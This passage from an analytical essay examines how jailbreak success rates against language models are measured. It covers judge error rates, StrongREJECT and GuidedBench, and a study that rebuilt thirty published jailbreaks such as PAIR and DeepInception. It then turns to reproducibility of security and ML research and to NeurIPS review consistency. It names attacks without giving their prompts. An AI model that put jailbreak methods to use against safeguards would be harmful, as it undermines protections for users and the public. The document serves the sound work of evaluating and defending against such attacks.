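Suppose that 10% of a model's replies are truly harmful. The judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 replies, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 180 of the 900 harmless ones. The measured rate is 27%, nearly three times the true rate, and two thirds of the apparent successes are mistakes. In general, if $a$ is the true rate, $c$ the share of harmful replies the judge catches and $w$ the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags,

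$$\text{measured rate}=c\,a+w\,(1-a).$$

Repeated attempts make this much worse. Suppose researchers give an attack ten tries at each request and count the request as a success if the judge flags any reply. If all ten tries fail and the judge has a 20% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one wrong flag is $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%, so the researchers would report a success rate of about 89% for an attack that never worked.

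That calculation is probably too pessimistic because it assumes that the judge's errors are independent, whereas replies to the same request tend to resemble each other. If the judge never wrongly flagged replies to half of the requests and did so 40% of the time for the other half, its average error would still be 20%, but the reported rate would be about 50%. The problem remains even with a much better judge. If the judge in the example wrongly flagged only 5% of harmless replies, it would label 94.5% of single replies correctly, but ten failed attempts per request would still produce a reported success rate of 40% if the errors were independent.

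Researchers who know the judge's error rates can correct a single-attempt figure by solving the equation for $a$. In the example, $(0.27-0.20)/(0.90-0.20)$ recovers the true 10%. But the error rates must be measured on the same attack and model. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two models each comply 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, the measured rates are 60% and 46%, and one model looks safer.

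### How the scoring problem came to light

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a paper that claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4. That paper had printed part of a reply that appeared to contain dangerous instructions, but they found that the full replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

They then tested the judges. Five paid labelers rated 1,361 replies produced with 17 jailbreaks, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1. The simplest judge, which counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, scored replies 0.48 too high on average. Four judges that used language models scored them between 0.15 and 0.35 too high, while OpenAI's moderation tool scored them 0.16 too low.

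StrongREJECT, the judge they proposed, gives a refusal a score of zero. Any other reply gets the average of two ratings, for how specific and how convincing it is, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

Its average error was within about 0.02 of zero, as was that of another new judge, HarmBench.

Older judges gave scores that were too high because they mainly checked whether the model was willing to answer. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks also tend to make models less capable. They applied 37 jailbreaks to harmless exam questions, and those best at preventing refusals tended to lower GPT-4o's scores. A model could therefore comply with a harmful request and still give a useless answer. When they scored the same jailbreaks on 313 harmful requests, most did much worse than their original papers had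 reported, though a few, including PAIR and PAP, held up.

Older judges stayed in use after better ones appeared. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 37 jailbreak papers that were highly cited or had appeared at leading conferences, and found that phrase matching was still the most common scoring method. Reviewers had probably accepted some of these papers with that scoring. When *GuidedBench* re-scored ten jailbreaks, the best averaged about 30%, although papers had reported success rates above 90% for some of them. The figures aren't directly comparable, because *GuidedBench* gives partial credit. Its judge checks each reply against a short list of items that a useful answer would contain. If every reply contained a third of the items, the jailbreak would score 33%, while a yes-or-no judge might score the same replies 100% or 0%.

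Huang and colleagues also found that some older judges undercounted successful attacks, marking harmful replies as harmless because they came with a disclaimer or a lot of irrelevant text. Not every published rate is therefore too high, though the largest documented errors are overestimates.

Studies report very different results for language models as judges. In the GuidedBench study, two experts labeled 700 randomly chosen replies, and three model judges agreed with them between 89% and 97% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 93% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,642 human labels, found that four judges did little better than chance. But its labelers saw only replies that another judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals that any judge gets right.

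Both results can be true. The judge in the invented example with 5% wrong flags is right about 94.5% of all replies, but a third of the replies it flags are harmless. The success rate is calculated from flagged replies, so high agreement on a random sample is only weak evidence that the rate is accurate. The audit also found that judges often agreed on the wrong answer, so a majority vote would not fix the problem. In one comparison, an attack that generates many replies and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful had the highest success rate of those tested, but the lowest after correction for wrong flags.

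### Eight attacks under three judges

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026) shows how much these choices can matter within a single experiment. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues ran eight jailbreaks against three open models, using the same 50 requests. They scored the replies with phrase matching, a classifier trained on human preferences, and a language model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions.

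| What they scored | Phrase matching | Trained classifier | Language model with StrongREJECT's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight attacks, average | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| The attack with the widest gap | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception, another of the eight | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Unaltered requests, sent 100 times each to one model | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The attack with the widest gap ranked first under two of the judges and last under the third. On one model, 31 of the 50 replies chosen for scoring only restated the request. Such a reply is not a refusal, but it doesn't help an attacker. The DeepInception results show that no simple correction would reconcile the judges, because the classifier is stricter than the language model on one attack and far more lenient on another.

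The ranking of two attacks reversed when the limit on replies changed. On one model, an attack that could generate up to 25 replies per request had a 64% success rate, compared with 32% for DeepInception, which could generate only one. When Nguyen and colleagues limited both to five replies, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. They point out that the new limit also cut the first attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

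The last row of the table involves no jailbreak. When the researchers sent each unaltered request to this model once, all three judges gave a success rate of zero. After 100 tries per request, every request had at least one reply without a refusal phrase. One researcher read the replies and estimated informally that 42% of the requests had produced a real success. Counting every reply without a refusal phrase as a success therefore overstated the rate, but the 42% is still a safety problem because it suggests that a model that refuses once may comply later.

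All three models were small, the researchers ran the experiment once, and nobody checked the third judge against human labels for these replies. That judge also used a language model that had helped build some of the attacks. The study shows that success rates depend heavily on how they are measured, but because the researchers did not try to reproduce the original results, it does not show that any particular published rate is wrong.

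### Thirty attacks rebuilt from their papers

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the largest attempt to do that, had a more favorable result. It used AI agents to rebuild 30 published jailbreaks. One agent turned each paper into a detailed plan, another wrote the code, and a third checked the code against the plan. The agents could consult the original code for the 22 attacks where it was available. The team then tested each attack on the requests and target model from one of the main results in its original paper, using that paper's judge where feasible.

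On average the reproduced rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Misses in opposite directions cancel out in that average, however. The typical gap, ignoring direction, was about six points. Eighteen of the 30 attacks came within five points of the published figure, and two matched it exactly. Four came out more than ten points higher and two more than ten points lower. These six show the range:

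| Attack | Target model | Published rate | Reproduced rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-SRI | GPT-4o | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| DeepInception | GPT-4 | 41.6% | 42.0% |
| PAIR | GPT-4 | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| SATA-MLM | GPT-4o | 68.0% | 88.0% |
| SCP | GPT-4 | 91.8% | 80.0% |
| ISA | GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 56.0% |

The procedure favored agreement in one respect. If an attack fell more than ten points short of its published rate, a more capable agent got one chance to repair the code, and the team kept the repair if it did at least as well. The team made no such correction to attacks that exceeded their published rates. It reports that this step reduced the average shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without the repairs, the average for all 30 attacks would have been one or two points below the published rates. That is still close agreement, and the repairs were legitimate if the original code was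 faulty, but the figure of 0.26 slightly overstates the agreement.

The shared judge is a more serious limitation. If a paper's judge counts many harmless replies as harmful, a faithful reproduction with the same judge will too. Jailbreak Foundry is good evidence that researchers reported what they measured and that others can measure it again, but not that the replies were harmful. Published jailbreak success rates therefore appear to be fairly reproducible but often unreliable.

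Reproduction also depended heavily on having the original code. For five of the attacks, Fang and colleagues compared versions built from the paper alone with versions built from the paper and the code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it; the papers reported an average of 77.0%. One attack's success rate was 48.6 percentage points lower without the code. A low success rate in a reproduction based only on the text is therefore weak evidence that the paper exaggerated.

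*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standardized test suite, reports that some published success rates could not be reproduced. The reasons it gives include that papers define success differently and that newer models may resist older attacks. This is compatible with Jailbreak Foundry's results, because Fang and colleagues matched each paper's conditions, while a standard benchmark has to use its own.

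### Three claims that need different evidence

Jailbreak papers often use a single percentage to support three claims: that the attack works on a given case, beats earlier attacks, and works on models in general.

Researchers can show that an attack works in a single case without a success rate. They need one request that the model normally refuses, the full reply, the exact model version and settings, and a competent person who has read the reply and confirmed that it is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of "existence proof" from their criticism because it can reveal a real weakness without measuring how common it is. A reviewer can check it in minutes if the researchers print the reply in the paper or provide it privately. A cut-off reply, like the one in the paper with the 43% claim, is not enough.

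A claim to beat earlier attacks is much harder to support. Researchers must test both attacks on the same requests and models, with the same number of attempts and the same computing power, and the older attack must be properly tuned. They should also send the unaltered requests equally often for comparison. They must know the judge's error rates for each attack, because the judge may wrongly flag more replies if an attack produces garbled ones. Finally, the difference must be too large to put down to chance. With 50 requests for each attack, even a gap of 15 points could easily be luck.

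Jailbreak Foundry reproduced reported results closely, but its figures do not establish which attack is best because it kept each paper's own settings. Some attacks used far more computing power per request than others.

To claim that an attack generalizes, researchers need results on models they did not use to develop it, preferably from several companies. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten models with one judge, and found that success depended heavily on the model. One attack succeeded on every request for one model and on none for another. The average success rate across all attacks was 79% on GPT-3.5-Turbo but 9% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Half of the attacks never worked on GPT-OSS-120B, yet one succeeded 82% of the time.

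However, 20 of the 30 attacks did generalize to some extent, with a success rate of at least 50% on six or more of the ten models. Testing an attack on one model doesn't show whether it generalizes this well, and an average over several models can hide a complete failure on one of them.

### When the tested model is gone

All 30 results that Jailbreak Foundry tried to match came from commercial models that run on a company's servers, 29 of them OpenAI's. Outsiders can repeat such a test only while the company offers the same version, which is partly why *A Coin Flip for Safety* left commercial models out of its experiments.

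Retiring a model affects the three claims differently. If the researchers saved the full reply, others can still judge whether it was harmful, although they have to trust that the model produced it. Nobody can recheck a comparison with earlier attacks by rerunning them on the retired model with more attempts or better tuning, and a new comparison on a current model would be a different test. Generalization is the easiest to keep testing, because new models keep appearing. But an old attack's failure on a new model doesn't show that the original result was wrong, because the company may have trained the new model to resist it.

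The model used as a judge can also become unavailable. Most of the papers in Jailbreak Foundry's sample scored replies with a version of GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and Souly and colleagues warn that scores from a hosted model may not be reproducible if the provider changes the model. They also released a small judge that researchers can run on their own computers.

Testing at least one open model as well as commercial ones would give later researchers a target they can keep a copy of. Saving every reply would help even more, because others could rescore the attack years after the target is gone, using a better judge or a different rule for combining attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping all prompts and replies in order, including the failures. A complete archive of successful jailbreaks would contain a lot of dangerous text, so researchers would have to restrict access, but reviewers would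 need to see it before deciding on the paper.

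## Why code that runs is not enough

Jailbreak Foundry came close to most published jailbreak rates, but it would also have reproduced the original judges' mistakes. Any rerun of an original experiment has this limit. Conferences have nevertheless encouraged reruns more than any other kind of check, and several teams have now tried them on hundreds or thousands of papers.

### Rerunning, repeating and checking the test

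Under the definitions the US National Academies adopted in 2019, a result is reproducible if another team gets consistent results from the same code and data, and replicable if another team reaches a consistent answer to the same question with its own methods or data. A result can be both without being valid, because validity requires that the test support the claim. Older papers can be confusing because ACM, the computing society whose badges many conferences award, used "reproducible" and "replicable" the other way round until 2020.

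The invented classifier from earlier scores 90% on unaltered images and 70% under its designers' weak attack, but its robust accuracy is at most 20%. Suppose the designers' script also has a bug, so that it creates the attacked images but scores the originals. The script prints 90%, the paper reports 90%, and anyone who runs the downloaded code will also get 90%. A team that writes its own script from the paper's description will probably avoid the bug and get 70%. That is still far too high, and only someone who questions the attack and builds a better one will find that robust accuracy is at most 20%.

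The code for Sabre, a published image defense, ran, for example, but the reported robustness was invalid. A rerun can also cover less than its label suggests. *SoK: Towards a Unified Approach of Applied Replicability for Computer Security* describes XCHECK, a system that scans 3D-printed medical devices for signs of tampering. XCHECK earned a "Results Reproduced" badge, but the committee only reanalyzed the designers' existing scans. It did not print and scan new devices, although the way an object lies in the scanner may affect the result. This is understandable because few committees have a CT scanner.

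A failed rerun doesn't prove that a result was wrong, either. The same work describes a prize-winning 2021 study of website cookies. When researchers ran its code in January 2025, 15% of the 6,940 listed addresses no longer worked, and a sample of sites declared fewer than half as many advertising cookies as before. The web had changed, so the original counts may have been accurate.

### Ten years of security code

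The broadest evidence on whether published machine-learning code in security still works comes from Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (2023). They looked for every paper at ACM CCS, IEEE S&P, NDSS and USENIX Security from 2013 to 2022 whose authors had trained a machine-learning model and reported its performance, and found 744. Many of these papers are not about attacking or defending AI systems but use machine learning for other tasks, such as guessing passwords or detecting malicious PDF files. The rates for attack and defense papers alone could therefore be higher or lower than the study's overall rates.

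The team searched the papers, the web and the authors' sites for code, and found it for 298 papers, or 40%. They then tried to run it, spending at most an hour on setup and debugging and at most ten hours on training a model. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure. When attempts to run the same code gave different results, they kept the most favorable one.

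Of the 298 sets of code, 56% did not run, 20% ran and gave the same results as the paper, and 4% ran but gave different results. The rest ran but lacked some input or output that the team needed for a comparison. One program that was supposed to demonstrate a performance gain printed only "DONE!". The team reproduced the results of about 8% of all 744 papers.

This figure is dismal, but it is a poor measure of how often the papers were wrong. Fifty-nine sets of code gave matching results and only 11 gave different ones, so code that produced comparable results agreed with the paper about five times out of six. Olszewski and colleagues mostly found missing and broken code, and rarely found results that contradicted the paper.

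The one-hour limit probably makes the 20% too low. The most common obstacle was software packages that had changed or disappeared since publication, and code from 2013 got the same hour as code from 2022. A student who wanted to build on a paper would spend more than an hour. The 5% tolerance pushes the figure up, and Olszewski and colleagues acknowledge that it is generous for a test that uses the authors' own code. A malware detector with a published accuracy of 99% would pass with 94.1%, despite making about six times as many mistakes.

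Repeating a study independently depends more on the paper's description than on its code, and the descriptions were often incomplete too. More than a third of the papers (267) did not describe the model's settings at all, and 168 did not describe how it was trained.

Olszewski and colleagues did not check whether any of the code was correct, and they acknowledge that a reproducibility study will not detect bad code that leads to a false claim. The 59 reproduced papers could include several like the invented one that reports 90%.

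### Whether artifact committees help

USENIX Security introduced artifact evaluation in 2020. To see whether artifact evaluation committees had made a difference, Olszewski and colleagues compared the share of papers with available code before 2020 with the share from 2020 onward. They shuffled the data between the two periods 10,000 times, and 6.8% of the shuffles produced a larger difference than the real one (p = 0.068). They had set the threshold for evidence of a difference at 0.5%, so they concluded that the difference was not statistically significant and that the committees "have yet to achieve their intended goals".

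The test can't support the second half of that conclusion. USENIX was the only one of the four conferences with a committee during those years, so most of the papers in the "after" group couldn't have gone through one. If USENIX supplied a third of the papers and its committee raised its share of papers with code by 20 percentage points, the overall share would have risen by less than seven points, which is easy to miss.

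There were also very few years to compare. If the test shuffled ten yearly figures, as the description suggests, there are only

$$\binom{10}{3}=120$$

ways to choose which three years count as "after". The smallest possible p-value would then be 1/120, or 0.8%, and no effect of any size could have met the 0.5% standard.

The test measured whether code was available, but a committee's main job is to check whether it works. At USENIX, code that had gone through the committee seemed to run more often, though there were too few cases for a statistical test. Even a lower p-value in the availability test would not have shown that committees increased code sharing, because researchers might have begun sharing more code without them.

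A follow-up by Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (2025), made a better comparison. It examined 2,009 papers on all kinds of security research from four less prominent conferences between 2013 and 2023. ACSAC and WiSec had had committees since 2017, while AsiaCCS and EuroS&P had none. Of the 579 papers that came with code or data, 35% had code that ran under similar time limits. Only 3.9% of all 2,009 papers had code that both ran and was written to reproduce the paper's results.

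At ACSAC, code that had gone through the committee ran more often than code that hadn't. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 7 to 54 percentage points. At WiSec the interval ran from 18 points worse to 27 points better, so the committee there may have helped, hurt or made no difference. A difference in procedure could explain this. ACSAC's committee spends a month going back and forth with authors, who can fix problems as they come up. WiSec's committee tries the code and tells the authors the result.

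Even the ACSAC result doesn't prove that the committee improved anything, because authors choose whether to submit their code, and those who do may be the ones whose code already worked.

Badges also go out of date. In the follow-up, about a quarter of the 22 papers with a "Results Reproduced" badge had code that no longer ran. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* (Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson, 2026) reports attempts to reuse 97 sets of code and data with that badge, of which 43 (44%) succeeded. Around 12% of the sets were missing or incomplete. Of the complete ones, 27% needed resources that are hard to obtain, and 22% failed to run within an hour. These failures don't show that the committees were careless, because they tested the code when it was new and may have had access to private data or special equipment.

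A committee can do all of this well and still approve an invalid result. The script that prints 90% would qualify for the highest badge, since it runs, comes with its data and reproduces the paper's main number.

### What a working program can hide

Reading the code alongside the paper can catch mistakes that running the code would miss. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent do this for 100 randomly chosen empirical papers. The agent found code for 87 of them and reported 609 discrepancies, rating 388 of them high or medium severity. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged only 10% wrong or trivial. For just 8% of the papers, the agent could find the code behind every result it traced.

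Most of the discrepancies were missing code or differences between what a paper described and what its code did. An audit like this might well reveal that a script scores the wrong images, but it is less likely to reveal a badly chosen attack, because the code would still match the paper.

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) looked directly for flaws in how researchers design and report their tests. The team reviewed all the papers centered on language models that they could find at four leading security conferences and four software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these 72 papers, 38 were about the security or safety of language models themselves, and the rest used the models for tasks such as finding bugs. Two reviewers assessed each paper for nine pitfalls and then discussed their differences.

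| Pitfall | Papers where it was present throughout | Including partial and likely cases | Cases the authors discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning: training on web data without checking it for tampering | 3 | at least 20 | 0 |
| Label inaccuracy: relying on a model's labels or verdicts without validating them | 8 | 15 | 9 |
| Data leakage: training on data that overlaps with the test or would not be available in practice | 15 | 47 | 10 |
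| Model collapse: training on the output of other models | 10 | at least 10 | 0 |
| Spurious correlations: the model learns a shortcut unrelated to the task | 4 | 22 | 2 |
| Context truncation: the input is too long for the model, so part of it is cut off | 14 | 24 | 10 |
| Prompt sensitivity: using one fixed or vague prompt | 13 | 23 | 5 |
| Surrogate fallacy: applying findings to models that nobody tested | 14 | 34 | 5 |
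| Model ambiguity: not identifying the exact model version | 53 | 62 | 0 |

Every paper had at least one pitfall, and authors discussed only 15.7% of these pitfalls. Papers on the security and safety of language models averaged just under two clear pitfalls each, roughly the middle of the range.

*Chasing Shadows* shows in one experiment how working code can reproduce a false result. Evertz and colleagues trained a model to spot vulnerable code and deliberately added a fifth of the test examples to its training data. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, rose by 0.08 to 0.11. The program would run without crashing or looking odd, and anyone who reran it with the same data would get the same inflated score.

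The finding that every paper had a pitfall is less serious than it sounds, because the most common one by far was failing to give the exact version of a model. That makes a study hard to repeat, but it doesn't make the result false. It can still matter a good deal for attack papers. Evertz and colleagues ran the same 16 types of attack on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, either of which a paper could mean by "GPT-3.5 Turbo", and measured success rates of 4.6% and 16.1%.

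Some of the other counts include suspected cases. For 27 of the 47 papers counted as having data leakage, the reviewers inferred it from circumstances, such as test data having been online before a company trained its model. Evertz and colleagues tested this suspicion for one well-known dataset and found no sign of leakage. They gave seven models the first half of each of 100 code functions and 100 descriptions of code changes, and none of the models could complete any of them.

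Authors can mention these problems even when they can't avoid them, as can happen because companies seldom disclose what they trained their models on. The 15.7% is therefore perhaps the most informative number in the study, although it also depends on the reviewers' judgment. Their agreement averaged 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Thousands of reruns by AI agents

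Olszewski and colleagues needed eight person-years for their first study. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and AlphaXiv, a website for discussing papers, tried to cover an entire conference in 19 days. From 15 July to 2 August 2026, Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* invited volunteers to run their coding agents on papers accepted by ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents tested each paper claim by claim and published a logbook of their work. An automated judge then read the logbook and gave a verdict on each claim.

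Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Hugging Face's own account, reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Participants fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12%. For 242 papers, independent attempts gave conflicting results.

The 23% is not an error rate for ICML papers. Suppose a paper makes five claims, all true, and each has a 5% chance of getting a wrong "falsified" verdict. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

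$$1-0.95^5\approx 23\%.$$

Each paper also had about three logbooks on average, and each logbook was another opportunity for error. Some authors confirmed the problems and began correcting their papers, but other falsifications turned out to be wrong on review. The 51% is also hard to interpret, because one verified claim out of several may not be the important one.

The judge assessed the evidence in each logbook rather than the paper itself. In a reply to ProCreations, who was in second place, another user tallied the public verdicts again and found 405 claims marked both verified and falsified. One was a mathematical statement about a range of values that included its endpoint. An agent that tested the endpoint found that the statement failed there. Another agent tested values inside the range, attributed a near miss close to the boundary to slow convergence, and got a "verified". The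 same language model judged both logbooks, and each verdict was reasonable given what the logbook contained, but the first agent had run the better test.

Many experiments were also small. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who asked. Hugging Face instructed the agents to run at least one substantial experiment per claim where feasible, and to label anything much smaller than the original as "toy". A toy result earned one point instead of two. In one logbook, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, a participant measured only whether a model solved more problems when it had several tries. The participant described this as a faithful stand-in for claims about better reasoning and lower cost, but expected only toy-scale points for it.

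The instructions also allowed agents to replace a commercial model with a similar open one if the model was not the paper's contribution. A result from the replacement model did not count as "toy" if the agent documented the change. This is sensible for many papers but risky for attacks, because Jailbreak Foundry's tests showed that an attack's success can depend almost entirely on the target model.

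A commercial audit of the same conference gives some idea of what thorough reruns cost. SAI, a company co-founded by the computer scientist Chenhao Tan, reviewed all 168 papers that ICML had chosen for talks. It completed 105 reproductions at a median cost of about $8,900 per paper, and 17 papers cost more than $100,000 each, according to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. SAI could reproduce more than 80% of the claims for only eight papers. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) counts those eight out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, rather than out of all 105, but the share is below 10% either way.

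As 程 points out, failure to reproduce a paper is very different from fraud. The causes included missing files, broken software and, for four papers, models that companies had since withdrawn. But SAI also found contradictions that a simple rerun might have missed. One paper's selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the version its authors released had trained 6.31%. That claim would have been false even if the released model had matched every accuracy figure in the paper.

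The ICML totals cover all of machine learning, so they give no rate for attack and defense papers. The closest case Abid describes is a flawed theorem about robustness. Abid concludes that agents can help conferences handle the growing number of papers, but that people still have to look for bad assumptions.

### A place to publish reruns

People who rerun other researchers' work have had few places to publish it. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge has tried to change this since 2018, when Joelle Pineau started it at ICLR as a small community experiment. In its early years, participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported the results, and some university courses used the challenge for teaching. The organizers later favored studies that also tested how far a claim extends. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announced that the challenge would be an official track of the 2026 conference,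 its first dedicated place at a major machine-learning conference.

The journal TMLR reviews the reproducibility papers in place of the ordinary NeurIPS process. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, TMLR must accept a paper first, and the challenge's committee then checks mainly whether it fits the track. Authors present their papers in Sydney alongside the other NeurIPS papers, but the work belongs to TMLR's proceedings. TMLR reviews papers all year, so authors can finish a slow experiment and submit it without waiting for the next annual deadline. To qualify for the 2026 conference, however, they needed a decision by 30 September.

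NeurIPS says that a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a confirmation, and acknowledges that the field's usual demand for novelty gives researchers little reason to attempt replications. USENIX Security, by contrast, excludes replications. The NeurIPS track accepts plain reruns as well as studies that test a claim under new conditions, so an adaptive re-test of a published defense could probably qualify. However, the original paper must have been published in 2025 or later by a top machine-learning conference or journal. That rules out every defense in the three image audits, and it may also rule out newer defenses from security conferences.

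## What acceptance rewards and how much of it is chance

The new NeurIPS track rewards people who check published work, but most researchers respond to what conferences accept in their main programs. Critics of conference review start from the premise that acceptance favors strong positive results. Researchers also commonly complain that acceptance is a lottery. These complaints partly conflict, because a pure lottery would not favor any kind of result.

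### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS has twice tested how much its decisions depend on who the reviewers are. In 2014, two independent committees reviewed the same 166 papers and disagreed on 43 (25.9%). In 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large, its program chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

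The NeurIPS chairs chose 10% of submissions at random. They gave each of these papers two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split those people at random into two committees, each with its own copy of the paper. The authors knew about the experiment, but the reviewers and area chairs did not. The chairs told the authors to answer each set of reviews independently. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless there was a fatal flaw.

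When the first reviews came out, 882 of the duplicated papers were still under consideration.

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee did not accept |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee did not accept | 96 | 580 |

The 580 include 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews.

The committees disagreed about 107 + 96 = 203 papers, or 23.0%. On average they accepted a share $a=22.7\%$ of the papers. Two committees that picked papers at random at the same rate would disagree with probability

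$$2a(1-a)=2\times0.227\times0.773\approx 35.1\%,$$

so the real committees disagreed about a third less often than random ones would have.

The 23% looks fairly reassuring only because both committees rejected most papers and therefore agreed about most. For someone reading the accepted papers, it matters more how often one committee rejected a paper the other had accepted. This happened for 203 of the two committees' 401 acceptances (50.6%), compared with the 77.3% expected if the committees had chosen at random. The rate in 2014 was 49.5%, so in both years about half of the accepted papers would have changed if other people had reviewed them.

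Some of these disagreements were judgment calls rather than mistakes. The chairs later showed area chairs the reviews from the other committee and got feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the area chair called the paper a borderline case that could have gone either way. In 45%, the area chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, they thought the other committee had been right. In more serious cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a methodological flaw that the other had missed. NeurIPS rejected four papers for a fatal flaw after one committee had accepted them, including one that the committee had chosen to highlight.

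Authors may have distorted the result slightly, since some put more effort into defending whichever copy had the better scores. For 50 papers, they replied only to the reviews of that copy. NeurIPS accepted two of those 50, so these cases can explain almost none of the 203 disagreements. Authors who replied to both sets of reviews but put more effort into one are harder to count. The duplicated papers had a lower acceptance rate than the others, 22.7% against 25.8%, possibly because of this uneven effort.

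### Accepting fewer papers

Area chairs had marked which of their decisions could move up or down, and Beygelzimer and colleagues used these marks to estimate what would have happened if NeurIPS had been stricter or more lenient. "Orals" and "spotlights" are accepted papers that a conference singles out for attention.

| What each committee accepts | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | The same figure for random committees |
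|---|---|---|---|
| Only orals and spotlights | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| Everything it accepted except papers that could move down | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| The papers it actually accepted | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Those plus rejected papers that could move up | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because even random committees agree less often about a shorter list. But the stricter rules also improved less on chance. The actual decisions were 35% better than random, while the choice of orals and spotlights was only 8% better. The 8% figure is based on only 54 selections, and committees also consider how widely interesting a paper is when they choose what to highlight. Still, the results give no reason to think that a low acceptance rate makes a conference's choices more dependable. A more lenient rule than the one NeurIPS used in 2021 would not have helped either,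 since it was also 35% better than random.

Later estimates for ICLR rely on statistical models, because ICLR has not run such an experiment. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public scores from 2017 to 2025 to estimate that two committees would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over time. The method may understate disagreement, since it predicted 21.9% for NeurIPS 2021, when the actual figure was 26.6% excluding withdrawn papers.

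Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, found that the scores reviewers give before any discussion have become less consistent. They simulated a conference that accepts the 32% of papers with the highest average initial score. A rerun with new reviewers would have accepted 56% of those papers again in 2023 but only 47% for the 2027 conference. Most of the drop in the last year came from fewer reviews per paper and a rating scale with fewer levels. ICLR does not decide by initial scores alone, so these figures describe the first round of reviews better than they describe final decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues, like Huang, found no trend in the final scores.

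More reviewers would help less than one might expect. In the Arbuzov model, each reviewer's reading of a paper is the paper's quality plus an error whose variance is $v$ times the variance of quality. The average readings of two panels of $k$ reviewers then have a correlation of

$$\frac{1}{1+v/k}.$$

For ICLR 2027, $v$ is 4.21, which gives a correlation of 0.42 for a panel of three reviewers. Doubling the panel to six would raise it to only 0.59. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that returning to the 2026 average of 3.9 reviews per paper would take about fifty more working years of reviewing but improve the list of accepted papers by about two percentage points.

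### Agreement is not accuracy

In that model, "quality" means the part of a paper's scores that its reviewers agree on. If every reviewer is impressed by high robust accuracy and none can tell that the attack used to measure it was weak, the high accuracy counts as quality. A conference could therefore remove all chance from its decisions and still choose the wrong papers.

Later citations can be used to check reviewers' scores without relying on reviewers to agree. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. The scores had almost no correlation with later citations among accepted papers (0.05) and a weak but visible correlation among rejected papers (0.22). Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying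 poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

The low correlation among accepted papers is partly due to selection, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a correlation shrinks when one of the two quantities hardly varies. Citations are also a poor measure of whether a result is true, since a defense that many papers try to break will be cited by each of them. The follow-up therefore gives reason to doubt fine distinctions between accepted papers, but it can't show whether accepted papers have better evidence than rejected ones.

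### How a preference for large gains selects weak tests

Chance alone would not make the published evidence worse. If a conference accepted a random quarter of its submissions, weakly tested defenses would be about as common among the accepted papers as among the submissions. The evidence gets worse only if committees favor something that weak testing produces more often than thorough testing does.

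Acceptance may reward large gains in robust accuracy. Suppose a conference receives 100 papers on new defenses. Twenty teams ran strong tests, and four of them report a large gain. The other 80 ran weak tests, and 48 of them report a large gain. The committee accepts every paper with a large gain unless it notices that the test was weak.

| | Strongly tested | Weakly tested | Weakly tested share |
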